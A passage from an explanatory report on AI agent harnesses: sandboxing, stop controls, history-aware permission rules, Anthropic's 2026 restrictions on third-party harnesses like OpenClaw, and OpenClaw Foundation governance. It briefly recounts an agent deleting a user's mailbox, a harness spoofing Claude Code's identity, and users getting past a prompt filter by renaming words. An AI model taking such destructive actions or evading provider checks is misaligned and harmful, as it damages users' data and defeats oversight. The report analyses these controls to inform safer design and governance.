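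A sandbox would probably not have helped, since the agent needed a connection to the mail service to do its job. A limit on deletions per minute could have reduced the loss. A stop control on her phone could have saved the remaining messages, but only because she happened to be watching. It would also have had to work outside the conversation with the model, because a stop order sent as a chat message is just more text for the model unless the harness recognises it and ends the loop itself.

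### Rules about sequences of actions

Yue's agent did something plainly forbidden in a single step, but other harms depend on the order of steps. An agent may have good reason to read a confidential database and to email outsiders, and a company may permit both. But if the agent reads the database and then emails an outsider, it could leak confidential data, and an allow-list that covers both actions would permit that sequence too.

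Kaptein and colleagues propose rules that take the agent's history into account. Each rule is a function

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1],

where A is the agent's identity, P the steps it has completed, s* the action it now proposes, and Σ a shared record of what other agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that the action breaks the rule. An ordinary allow-list uses only A and the type of s*, and always returns 0 or 1. The shared record matters when two agents together do what neither may do alone, as when a bank's advisory agent passes work to its trading agent across a barrier that is supposed to keep their information apart.

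The harness or runtime combines the results of all the rules into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ).

Suppose an agent has read a document with a sensitivity of 3 out of 5 and then tries to email someone outside the company. The paper's rule against leaks divides 3 by 5 and returns 0.6. Its rule on length returns a score that rises steadily towards 1 as the agent approaches its maximum number of steps, so after 40 of 100 steps the score is 0.4. The combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.6), or 0.76. The company decides in advance which scores lead to a block, a request for approval or some other response.

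These numbers are hard to defend as probabilities. An agent that has used 40 of its 100 steps has not broken the limit, yet it contributes 0.4 to the calculation. The multiplication also treats the risks as independent. Kaptein and colleagues list calibration as an open problem, and the paper contains no experiments.

The idea does not depend on exact decimal values, however. According to the paper, most of the rules a company would want are simple thresholds, such as requiring an approval before a high-risk agent contacts anyone outside. To apply them, the harness can keep a short record of the highest data sensitivity so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps, rather than reread the whole history. Somebody still has to label the data correctly, and the approval should identify the action it covers.

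The check must also happen before the action. A company that uses somebody else's agent service may receive only logs, which let it detect a forbidden sequence of actions but not prevent it.

### Who holds the switches

The harness's maker chooses the default settings, and many users never change them. On a user's own computer, Codex starts with no network access and can write only to the current workspace. OpenClaw starts with sandboxing off, according to its documentation. Li, Li and Li (2026), in *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, judge agents like OpenClaw insecure by default. Users can change both settings, and the security company Auth0 says that turning on OpenClaw's sandbox takes changing a couple of lines in its settings.

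A company's administrator can take some of these choices away from employees. At OpenAI, a requirements file that employees cannot override restricts Codex to its read-only mode or the mode that limits writing to the workspace. The company also blocks certain internet addresses, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and ties each login to its own workspace, where it can collect logs. Anthropic gives administrators similar control over which folders Claude Cowork may open and which local MCP servers it may use. These restrictions hold only as far as the company controls the computer and the accounts, and they don't apply to a different harness that an employee runs on a personal machine.

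The owner of a self-hosted OpenClaw has more control over its safety rules. NVIDIA's *How Do I Make Sure My Claw or Long‑Running Agent Is Secure* (2026) recommends open software such as OpenClaw because its owner can inspect and modify every layer of the harness. This access lets a careful owner find and repair a weak check, but it also lets a careless or malicious owner remove it. *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the version released in August 2026 added role-based permissions, stronger sandboxing, approval controls and auditing. These features let the owner of a shared installation restrict colleagues, but they don't let the OpenClaw Foundation restrict the owner.

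A hosted harness reverses this. With OpenAI's *Agents API*, OpenAI runs the Codex harness on its servers, including the compaction of long contexts, and the customer cannot edit that part. The customer still chooses the environment, supplies the tools, and decides what they can do, so one who connects a tool with power over a whole mailbox has made much the same decision as Yue.

### OpenAI's persistent agents and OpenClaw Enterprise

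Such locks matter most for persistent agents, which stay active between tasks and keep their memory and access. OpenAI has described how it runs these agents, including ones like OpenClaw, within the company. Its design combines trusted control-plane services, which manage the agents rather than do their work, with Codex's sandbox, automatic review, agent identity and a way to observe what agents do.

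In September, *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) announced a similar design that any organisation can run on its own computers. It also has a control plane and combines sandboxing, reviews by a language model and detailed permissions. It separates trusted from untrusted work and lets several groups share one installation. Lin presents it as a response to IT departments that ban OpenClaw and similar products because there is no common security standard.

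The resemblance is not independent support for the design, because OpenClaw Enterprise began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA then helped develop it, and both OpenAI and Red Hat are testing it internally.

The important difference is who chooses the parts. OpenAI relies on the sandbox of its own harness and decides how its staff may use it. An organisation that installs OpenClaw Enterprise can replace the model, the harness and the sandbox, and it controls the administrator settings. This avoids dependence on one supplier, but it also means that installations can differ in how secure they are. To judge a particular one, an outsider would have to inspect the sandbox and policies that the organisation chose.

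Lin offers no measurements of how well the protections work and says the software is suitable for internal pilots before its 1.0 release. An OpenAI engineer quoted in the announcement praises a pilot agent that can already trace a fault in an app, write a fix, and merge it into the company's code. For changes to production systems, NVIDIA's guidelines call for access limited to the task, independent checks, and human approval when the impact is high.

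### User-interface controls as a target for regulation

Most of these mechanisms are invisible to the person using the agent. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, suggest that regulators start with what the user can see and operate. They compare this with laws that require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails, which also make the sender build a system that removes people from the list.

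From an analysis of 22 agent systems, Feng and colleagues derive six features that a regulator could require:

- a visible record of the agent's reasoning, plans and actions
- controls to interrupt the agent or take over from it
- a "watch mode", which requires the user's supervision on sensitive sites and limits what the agent records there
- rules that users can write, including when the agent must ask for approval
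- memory that users can inspect and edit
- a display of whether the agent is in a sandbox and whether that sandbox is working properly

The second feature bears directly on Yue's case. A legal duty to provide a working stop control would require the maker to connect it to the harness's loop and decide whether the agent should abort, finish or undo an action already under way. The right choice depends on the task. Feng and colleagues also want evaluators to test whether such controls work as promised. This is essential because a stop button that only sends the model a message would look the same on the screen as one connected to the loop.

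The other features have problems. A model's displayed reasoning may not match the process that produced its action, and users may not pay attention in watch mode. The study describes existing controls but does not test whether requiring them reduces harm. It is unclear what a regulator would inspect when people direct an agent through WhatsApp, because Meta, not the harness maker, designs that interface. OpenClaw 2.0's browser workspace, which shows approvals and live activity, would be easier to inspect.

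Feng and colleagues advise regulators to start with the features developers have least reason to add on their own, especially a display of the sandbox's condition, which few products offer. That is sensible for products whose makers control the interface, but on self-hosted software the owner's incentives also matter. Few people would remove a stop button from their own agent, but many would turn off approval requests that interrupt their work, so a rule requiring stop buttons is likely to last longer than one requiring approval requests.

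## Who gains from owning a harness, and how can model companies restrict rival ones?

Besides choosing safety settings, a harness maker influences which model people use, where their data accumulates and how hard it is to leave. A company that makes both a model and a harness can also make its model expensive or unavailable in rival harnesses. Anthropic used that power against OpenClaw in 2026.

Harnesses and models are complements, so each is worth more when the other is cheap. Suppose someone will pay up to $100 a month for a working agent. If good harnesses are free, the seller of a model with no close rival can charge nearly the whole $100. If several equally good models compete at $20, the owner of a harness that users can't easily replace can charge nearly $80. Each owner therefore wants the other product to be cheap and replaceable. A company that sells both collects the full amount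 however it is divided between them, but an independent harness threatens that income because the company's customers can use it to switch models by changing one setting.

### What makes a harness hard to leave

A long-time OpenClaw user has memories, skills, connected accounts and approval rules. Skills are easy to move to another harness because they are mostly text files. Approval rules and chat connections use a format specific to one harness, so the user has to rebuild them after switching. A user who changes only the model keeps all of this.

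However, a user who changes the model in the middle of a task can lose some of the agent's reasoning, even when both models come from the same company. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the harness sends that reasoning back with later calls. According to OpenClaw's *Anthropic* guide, no other model can read the reasoning of Claude Sonnet 5.5. A session that moves to Sonnet 5.5 keeps reasoning from some older Claude models but loses any from Claude Opus 5.5.

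Harness makers also choose default models. A new OpenClaw setup with Anthropic's models selects Opus 5.5, which costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, twice the price of Sonnet 5.5. A harness maker can send customers to another company too. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of the capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a coding tool, with less than a week's notice. VentureBeat reports that Windsurf responded by promoting Google's Gemini.

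Owning a harness also gives a model company more usage data. The company receives the prompts that any harness sends it, but its own harness can record what users approved and when they interrupted. Anthropic's figures on how often people approve permission requests came from Claude Code, and the company could not have collected them in somebody else's harness.

Hosted harnesses tie customers more closely to the company that runs them. Claude Managed Agents is an Anthropic service that supplies the harness, sandboxes, credential handling and session history, so a developer who leaves has to replace all four. In the original version, Anthropic runs everything. Anthropic later let customers host the sandboxes themselves, and its *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which they can host the whole service. These customers keep the session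 history in their own database and choose whether requests reach Claude directly, through a cloud provider or through their own gateway.

Self-hosting removes the dependence on Anthropic's servers, but the service is still built around Claude. When Anthropic runs the harness, it can add a safety check for every customer at once. Customers who run the harness themselves have to install the new version before the check takes effect, so enforcement depends partly on them.

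### Who pays for safety work when the harness is free?

A free harness earns nothing from sales, and anyone who copies its code also gets its security fixes for free. The money for safety work has to come from people who gain in some other way, and the obvious candidates are companies that sell complementary products. OpenClaw Enterprise, for example, had help from OpenAI, which sells models, and from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. Model companies also have a reputational reason to contribute because, as VentureBeat points out, users often blame the model when a third-party harness fails.

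Operators bear some of the burden too, mostly in time spent on settings, though some checks also use tokens. In Huyut's simulated bank, having a second model review each action nearly doubled the amount of input text. On a flat subscription, that costs the user nothing extra until they reach a usage limit. An operator who is billed by the token pays for every check and so has a reason to turn the reviewer off. A model company's pricing can therefore affect how safely people run their agents, even if the company was thinking only about its own costs.

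### The cost of an always-on agent

Providers can lose money on flat subscriptions when subscribers run agents. Suppose a hypothetical plan costs $200 a month and the provider spends $5 to process a million tokens. The provider breaks even at 40 million tokens a month and loses money on any subscriber who uses more.

A person who makes 100 requests a day, at 5,000 tokens each, uses 11 million tokens in a month of 22 working days, which costs the provider $55. An agent that calls the model every two minutes, day and night, at 20,000 tokens per call, uses 14.4 million tokens a day. It passes the break-even point on the third day and costs the provider $2,160 over 30 days.

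Real plans have limits that would stop this agent. Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* describes a five-hour limit and a weekly limit. But a provider can afford to set a limit above the break-even point only if few subscribers reach it. Suppose the limit is 100 million tokens, which cost $500 to process, and every subscriber who stays below it uses 11 million. If 5% of subscribers reach the limit, the average cost per subscriber is about $77 and the plan is very profitable. If half of them do, the average is about $278. The plan starts to lose money when roughly a third of subscribers reach the limit, and always-on agents increase that share.

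Caching makes agents cheaper to run, because an agent mostly resends the same text and the provider can reuse its earlier processing. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for repeated input instead of $4. If 90% of the hypothetical agent's tokens cost a twentieth of the normal amount, its monthly cost falls from $2,160 to about $313, which is still more than the price of the plan. The saving depends on the harness keeping the beginning of each prompt unchanged, so two harnesses doing the same work can cost the provider very different amounts.

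Measured figures are scarce. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead*, written by a self-described demanding user, reports that OpenClaw cost the writer $25 to $50 a day at metered prices after their subscription stopped covering it in April. Over 30 days, that is $750 to $1,500. This is one person's bill at Anthropic's prices, so it doesn't show what a typical user spends or what the usage cost Anthropic.

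### Anthropic's restrictions, January to October 2026

Anthropic sells Claude in two main ways. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and log in to Anthropic's apps. Developers pay per token for the API, which lets other programs call the model, and they identify themselves with a key. By late 2025, some third-party harnesses were using subscribers' logins. OpenCode, for example, labelled its requests so that Anthropic's servers identified them as coming from Claude Code.

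In January 2026, Anthropic blocked this. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". His main reason was that unauthorised harnesses caused bugs and patterns of use that Anthropic could not diagnose. The new filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic began to reverse those bans. OpenCode's makers quickly launched a $200 plan, which reportedly accessed Claude through a business API.

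In mid-February, Anthropic added the restriction to its terms, limiting subscription logins to Claude Code and Claude.ai, according to ifeng's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度* (2026). OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI the same month.

Claude subscriptions stopped covering use through OpenClaw on 4 April. In an email to subscribers, which appears in the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic blamed third-party harnesses for an "outsized strain" on its systems and said the policy would start with OpenClaw and then extend to the others. Users could still run Claude in OpenClaw, but they had to pay through the API or through "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go addition to a subscription, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). Anthropic offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and discounts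 of up to 30% on prepaid usage. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that Steinberger and the investor Dave Morin had tried to change the company's mind and, by their own account, won a one-week delay.

The rules remained unclear for people who had OpenClaw hand its work to Claude Code. Peter Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had publicly allowed this, but that Anthropic still blocked parts of OpenClaw's system prompt. Users could get past the filter by renaming a few words. Steinberger declined to do that, so the feature worked in theory but not in practice.

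On 13 May, Anthropic announced a compromise that would start on 15 June. According to the code editor company Zed (2026), it divided usage into two pools, one for Anthropic's own tools and one for third-party agents and automated use. The second pool was a monthly credit of $20 on the Pro plan and $100 on the Max 5x plan, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*. Unused credit expired each month. When the credit ran out, automated work stopped unless the subscriber had turned on extra usage. Anthropic planned to charge usage against this credit at full API prices, which would be more expensive for heavy users of third-party tools, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*.

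Anthropic suspended the new system on 15 June, after about two hours. The company explained in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that third-party apps would continue to draw on subscription limits, as would two automated ways of running Claude: the Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and "claude -p", a command that gives Claude Code a single task without a conversation.

That did not restore every third-party harness. In July, *Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (Junaid, 2026) quoted a warning in the Pi harness that use through a Claude login was "billed per token". The difference is probably that Pi used the login directly, while the apps Anthropic had in mind worked through Anthropic's kit.

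### What can third-party harnesses use now?

On 7 October, Anthropic introduced a different monthly credit, for the API. According to its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, Max 5x subscribers receive $100 and Max 20x subscribers $200. Team plans receive $20 for each standard seat and $100 for each premium seat, up to a total of $500. Pro subscribers, who have the cheapest paid plan, do not receive the credit.

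A subscriber claims the credit by linking the plan to a developer account, and anyone with a key from that account then spends from the same balance. The credit covers the API, Claude Managed Agents and the Agent SDK, but not interactive Claude Code, extra usage, or Claude bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Unused credit expires at the end of each billing cycle. When the credit runs out, API requests stop unless the account holds purchased credits, and Anthropic never charges the excess to the subscription.

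Anthropic's list does not mention OpenClaw, but an operator can enter a key from the linked account into OpenClaw and spend the credit there. At Opus 5.5's price, $100 buys 25 million uncached input tokens. The hypothetical always-on agent would use those up in less than two days, even if output were free.

The credit is one of four routes. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* allows people to sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own subscription, even on another company's platform. It forbids developers to offer a Claude login inside their own apps or to route requests through their users' subscriptions. The fourth route is "linked billing", which Anthropic began testing in November and which lets people pay for Claude in a third-party app from their own Claude account. TMTPost's *Claude关联计费测试上线* reports that users must set a monthly limit of no more than $50 for apps still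 in testing. Monthly credits cannot be used for linked billing, according to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*.

| Route from a third-party harness to Claude | Does Anthropic allow it? | What pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own API key | Yes | Monthly API credits first, then purchased credits |
| An unmodified Claude Code that the user has signed in to | Yes | The subscription's limits |
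| Linked billing | Yes, in testing | The user's Claude account, but not monthly API credits |
| The subscription login, used directly by the harness | Not for developers acting for their users | Extra usage, where Anthropic permits an exception |

The last row is unclear. In *Logging in to your Claude account*, Anthropic reserves the right to let subscribers use certain third-party tools and to charge extra usage for them. OpenClaw's guide still explains how to paste in a subscription token, which OpenClaw then sends with a Claude Code version number. Anthropic prohibits tools that misrepresent their identity or route third-party traffic against subscription limits. However, its ban on acting for users more clearly covers a company with customers than software that subscribers run for themselves.

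### Capacity or lock-in?

Cherny defended the April cut-off as a matter of capacity: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." Computing power was short, and Anthropic gave priority to customers who used its own products or paid for the API. Axios adds that heavy use by agents can reduce availability for everyone else.

Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its closed harness and then locking out open source. Junaid makes a related complaint, that Claude Code can keep users even if it falls behind better harnesses, because users who leave lose the subscription discount. In *Anthropic bans third party auth*, another critic, drgore, attributes the ban both to the money Anthropic loses on people who automate heavily and to what it gains from keeping them in its own apps.

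A subscriber who reaches the weekly limit in OpenClaw strains Anthropic's systems about as much as one who reaches it running the same automated job in Claude Code, unless OpenClaw uses caching less efficiently. The April rule treated the two differently because of who made the harness, so capacity alone doesn't explain it well. A participant in the Hacker News discussion proposed rate limits on each login as a simpler answer. The May plan fits the capacity argument much better, because it put Anthropic's own "claude -p" in the same pool as OpenClaw. The current rules mix the two approaches. They let a rival harness draw on a subscription as long as Claude Code does the work inside it, so Anthropic keeps its own harness between the customer and the model.

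OpenAI took the opposite approach. In January, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced work with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions inside OpenCode. OpenClaw also accepts Codex subscriptions, along with plans from the Chinese providers Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reports that in May, when Anthropic announced the separate credit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered new business customers two months of free Codex use.

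This policy made sense for OpenAI, which was trying to win over Claude Code's customers, but it may not last. Axios notes that Anthropic had more of the heaviest users and too little computing power, and expects every provider to move away from unlimited use eventually. In the Hacker News discussion, users pointed to approving posts by OpenAI employees but could not find a formal policy. A harness maker who relies on OpenAI's permission therefore has little more security than one who relied on Anthropic's in 2025.

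### Why did OpenAI and DeepSeek open their harness code?

In August 2026, OpenAI invited other companies to build products on the open-source Codex harness. *Codex as a platform* (Bonamy and Choi, 2026) presents this as a way to put Codex into products and workflows that people already use. According to Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs, developers keep control of their own dashboards, business rules, records and approval steps, while Codex supplies the loop, the tools and the sandbox policies. In February, *Unlocking the Codex harness* (Chen, 2026) had already explained how to build Codex into other software. The source code was already public then, according to ericfode's notes on that post, also titled *Unlocking the Codex Harness*.

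Customers who let OpenAI host the harness can read the same code, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API*.

The Chinese company DeepSeek opened its own harness, DSH, within about a week of OpenAI's announcement. Zeztz (2026), in the Chinese commentary *OpenAI 与 DeepSeek 同时开放 Harness*, explains both releases as business decisions. OpenAI gives away a finished harness, and each product built on it can bring in payments for models, computing and subscriptions. For example, a company could sell an accounting agent under its own name and still pay OpenAI every time the agent runs.

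Developers can swap the model, tools, storage, sandbox, interface or even the loop in DeepSeek's harness, provided that each part follows DeepSeek's rules for connecting them. Zeztz argues that letting customers replace DeepSeek's own model can help the company, because easy comparison favors a challenger that competes on price. DeepSeek would also gain influence if other companies adopted its rules as a standard.

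OpenAI has been much less keen on open models. Zeztz recounts that Dean Ball, who works on strategy there, had argued about a month earlier that open models reduce the returns on frontier research. The economics of complements predicts this position, which Zeztz treats as hypocrisy. OpenAI earns its money from models, so a free harness increases demand for them, while a free model competes with them.

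Opening the code also spreads safety features. Every product built on the Codex harness starts with its sandbox policies and approval steps, which a small developer might never have written. But OpenAI can make developers keep them only in the version it hosts.

### Has control over model access served safety?

Anthropic's stated reasons for restricting third-party harnesses were capacity, cost and faults it could not diagnose. Neither these reasons nor the restriction itself addressed the harm an agent might do. After 4 April, an OpenClaw agent with no sandbox and full control of its owner's mailbox could still use Claude if the owner paid by the token. A rule aimed at safety would have made access depend on whether the harness had a sandbox or a permission gate.

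The other cut-offs were openly about competition. Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 and xAI's in January 2026. VentureBeat links both decisions to Anthropic's commercial terms, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products.

Model companies do restrict access for safety in other ways. Under a programme called Daybreak, OpenAI limits its more advanced cybersecurity capabilities to approved defenders doing authorised work, according to Plushcap. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 declines some requests related to cyberattacks, and when OpenClaw calls it with an API key, Anthropic can pass such a request to the older Sonnet 5. These restrictions depend on the user or the content of the request, so a provider can apply them whichever harness is used, but they don't stop a badly configured harness from deleting an inbox.

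A model company could in principle refuse to serve any harness that lacks a sandbox, but it would first need to know which harness was calling. OpenCode's disguise and the renamed words that got past Anthropic's filter suggest this is hard. Even an accurate label would not show whether the owner had turned the sandbox off. Anthropic's condition that other companies run Claude Code unmodified is more promising because it keeps the permission checks in the program, although users can still loosen the settings.

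Users can also leave a provider that restricts them. In March, before the OpenClaw cut-off, Hugging Face was already advertising open-weight models as a cheaper way to restore agents that had lost access to Claude subscriptions. Axios reported in April that some users were exploring models on their own machines, but gave no number. Users who switch to a local model escape the provider's refusals and account bans as well as its prices, while their agents keep access to their mailboxes. Anthropic's restriction may have saved computing power, but it can no longer apply safety rules to users who left for local models.

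## What changes when an AI company hires a harness's maker and a foundation takes the project?

On 15 February 2026, seven weeks before Claude subscriptions stopped covering OpenClaw, Peter Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. He wrote on his blog that OpenClaw could have become a huge company, but that he had already given 13 years to one company and did not want to build another. He wanted to make an agent that even his mother could use, which he thought would take access to the newest models and more work on safety. According to Fortune (2026), he was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also approached him.

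OpenAI hired Steinberger but did not buy OpenClaw. It had little reason to buy it, since the MIT licence already let anyone use the code. Sam Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to quickly become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*. Altman also said OpenClaw would move into a foundation and remain open source with OpenAI's support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Steinberger said the foundation would aim to support even more models and companies, and that OpenAI had promised him time to work on the project.

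### A neutral foundation with an OpenAI employee in charge

The OpenClaw Foundation debuted in July. It is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity, so it has no shareholders and nobody can buy it as they could a company. In its announcement, OpenClaw says the Foundation's purpose is to keep the software open, independent and under the MIT licence. It wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", where every model and every lab can connect on equal terms.

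The announcement names ten full-time employees, six in engineering and four in operations. The University of Michigan is the largest donor, and the other major donors are OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company. The announcement doesn't give amounts. OpenAI also pays for some of the project's model use, has helped harden the code, and has set up an internal team called Claw Labs, led by Steinberger, to work on improvements that both OpenAI and the project can use.

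He also still runs OpenClaw. The announcement, which he co-signed, says that "Peter keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones." If Anthropic and OpenAI wanted incompatible changes to how OpenClaw calls models, an OpenAI employee would decide between them. OpenAI has committed to keeping the project independent, but the announcement does not give the terms of that commitment or say who could enforce it.

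The announcement cites Linux as a model, and Linux's founder, Linus Torvalds, also has the final say over his project. But the Linux Foundation pays him, so he doesn't work for any of the companies that compete over Linux. The OpenClaw Foundation could copy that arrangement if it had the money and Steinberger wanted the job. He joined OpenAI partly for access to its unreleased research, which the foundation cannot offer him.

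Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, makes the case for the Foundation. When one company backs a popular project, users worry that it will change the licence or move free features into a paid version, and a neutral owner reduces that risk. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) calls Red Hat a sponsor, but another version of the post calls it a founding member. The difference matters because foundation members often have votes, while sponsors usually just give money.

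### Who holds each kind of control?

Control of OpenClaw includes several powers that different people can hold. Merge rights allow someone to add proposed changes to the official code. Release signing lets a user's computer check that an update came from the real publisher. Security disclosure is the private handling of newly found flaws before attackers learn of them. A fork, a copy of the code that somebody else develops independently, escapes some of these controls more easily than others.

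The best public evidence comes from the project's daily reports on its maintainers, who look after its code. The 11 May report (OpenClaw, 2026) counts 45 people with access to the project's repositories. Together, that report and the 25 May report (OpenClaw, 2026) identify four maintainers from Microsoft, three each from OpenAI and Tencent, two from Atlassian, and one each from NVIDIA, Red Hat and Hugging Face. Both reports predate the Foundation's public launch, though they already list some people as its staff.

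| What someone can control | Who holds it at OpenClaw | Would a fork escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright licence | The Foundation, according to the project's copyright notice | Yes, for all code already published |
| Trademark | Unclear: the July announcement and the README name no owner | Only by using another name |
| Merge rights | Maintainers at the Foundation and several companies, with Steinberger making the final decisions | Yes |
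| Release signing | A few maintainers with private credentials | Yes, but its users must trust a new publisher |
| Skill registry (ClawHub) | A Foundation employee runs it | Only if the fork does without ClawHub |
| Security disclosure | Maintainers at the Foundation, Atlassian, NVIDIA and Tencent | Yes, but it may learn of flaws later |
| Payroll | The Foundation pays its staff, and companies pay the maintainers they employ | Yes, but it must pay its own developers |

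The MIT licence limits the Foundation's power over the project. The August README, in another developer's copy of the repository, carries the notice "MIT © OpenClaw Foundation". The copyright owner can release later versions under stricter terms, but people who already have the code keep their rights to it. The notice also doesn't prove that the Foundation owns every line, because contributors normally keep the copyright in their work unless they sign it over.

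A trademark restricts the use of a project's name but not its code. Anthropic's complaint in January forced Steinberger to rename the project, but it did not remove any features. A company that forks OpenClaw can likewise keep all the code under a new name. Losing the name would still hurt a fork that depended on being easy to find.

Merge rights matter most for safety, because whoever has them can change the defaults. The roster lists people with access but does not specify who can merge into the main code, so some of the 45 may not be able to. Steinberger made 387 of the 737 commits (recorded changes to the code) in the report for 11 May and 240 of the 373 in the report for 25 May. These figures cover only two days, but they are consistent with the Foundation's statement that he makes the technical decisions. An undated copy of OpenClaw's contribution guide gives his role as "Benevolent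 Dictator", a half-joking open-source term for a founder with the final say.

The May reports list Steinberger under the Foundation, three months after he joined OpenAI. Counting maintainers by listed employer therefore gives OpenAI three and leaves out Steinberger, who is more powerful than any of them.

OpenClaw's maintainers seem to face few formal checks. The *Maintainer Handbook* asks them to talk to one another before they add settings, change the setup process, make very large changes or add a new repository, and only the last of these needs an administrator's approval. A maintainer who wants to weaken a safety default should therefore expect to discuss it first, but the handbook does not call for a vote.

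The power to publish is more concentrated. According to OpenClaw's *Release Branches*, an automated process on GitHub publishes the main package after a test run, while the project keeps its Mac signing credentials in a separate private system. OpenClaw's *Release and CI* restricts approvals, credentials and emergency rollback instructions to maintainers. In the May reports, all four people with a visible release role, including Steinberger, appear under the Foundation. Keeping this group small makes sense because a stolen signing key or a careless release could affect every operator who installs the update.

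Security reports go to a wider group. OpenClaw's *Security Policy* (2026) tells researchers to report flaws privately to the affected repository or to a central address. The maintainers with a security role include employees of Atlassian, NVIDIA and Tencent, and Tencent's security team also has a direct channel to the project. This brings in expertise that ten employees could not supply alone, but several companies with their own products may also learn about a flaw before the public does.

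### Forks and products built on OpenClaw

Forking a project is easy. OpenClaw had 81,000 forks by 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Most are probably not rival products, since developers on GitHub routinely fork a project just to propose a change. But Steinberger complains in the same article that companies often maintain a private fork and contribute nothing back.

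Keeping a fork up to date is much harder. The official repository had passed 80,000 commits by that date, about nine months after the project began, or nearly 300 a day. A fork's developers have to sort through those changes to find the security fixes, then check that each one works with their own code. A fork that falls behind keeps flaws that the official project has already publicly described.

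Some developers write a new agent from scratch instead. Koetsier's *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer* reports that Gavriel Cohen wrote NanoClaw, a smaller agent inspired by OpenClaw, in response to OpenClaw's security problems. The Foundation has no control over a rewrite, so people can leave this way whether they dislike safety rules or think the rules are too weak.

Large companies more often put OpenClaw inside a product of their own. Microsoft Scout, announced at the company's Build conference, uses OpenClaw technology to run always-on agents that have their own identities and work with little supervision. NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs OpenClaw with NVIDIA's open-weight models and OpenShell runtime. Red Hat (2026) offers OpenClaw on its Developer Sandbox, where a user pastes in a model provider's key and has a working assistant about a minute later. According to Red Hat, the agent never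 sees the user's credentials and cannot leave its network sandbox.

In each of these products, the company that packages OpenClaw chooses the protections. Red Hat's customers, for example, get a sandbox by default, and Red Hat can enforce its network limits because it runs the servers. The Foundation's choices still affect these customers through the shared code, but the host has more control over the settings that limit what an agent may access.

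This also limits what OpenAI gained by hiring Steinberger. Kilo's *OpenClaw founder to OpenAI...now what?* argues that the value of its own hosted version, KiloClaw, does not depend on who employs him. Kilo has an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but if Steinberger took the code in a direction it disliked, it could pay for a fork, as could Microsoft or Red Hat. An individual user unhappy with the project would have to wait for one of these companies to do so.

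### The Agentic AI Foundation

Seven months before the OpenClaw Foundation launched, the Linux Foundation set up a different kind of body, the Agentic AI Foundation. It began on 9 December 2025 with three projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic contributed MCP; Block, a payments company, contributed an open-source harness called goose; and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for giving coding agents written instructions about a project. By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects, according to *AAIF Hits 10 Projects* (Smith, 2026).

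Companies buy influence in the Agentic AI Foundation at published prices. Platinum members pay $350,000, or $370,000 if they do not already belong to the Linux Foundation. Gold members pay $150,000 less. Silver members pay $5,000 to $95,000, depending on company size. Associate members have no vote or board seat.

Platinum membership brings a guaranteed seat on the Governing Board and full voting rights on important policy decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation limits it to eight members and lists it as unavailable, so a ninth company cannot join at that level. The founding eight are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In February the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) appointed David Nalley as the board's chair and welcomed 97 more members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase at the Gold level. All these rights are subject to the foundation's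 charter, and the foundation can change the benefits at any time.

The board sets the foundation's strategy and budget and has appointed a Technical Committee, but it does not approve each change to the code. Each project gets its own rules for proposing and accepting changes, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains for its first three. The foundation says its chief technology officer is responsible for its standards and helps decide which projects join.

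Anthropic and OpenAI would each have a seat at this foundation, and neither could settle a policy disagreement alone. This protects neutrality between model companies better than OpenClaw's reliance on one person does, but it offers much less protection against something that all the big members want. For example, if a proposed security requirement would cost each of them money and mainly benefit the public, Anthropic and OpenAI would both have reason to oppose it, and consumer groups have no guaranteed seat from which to object.

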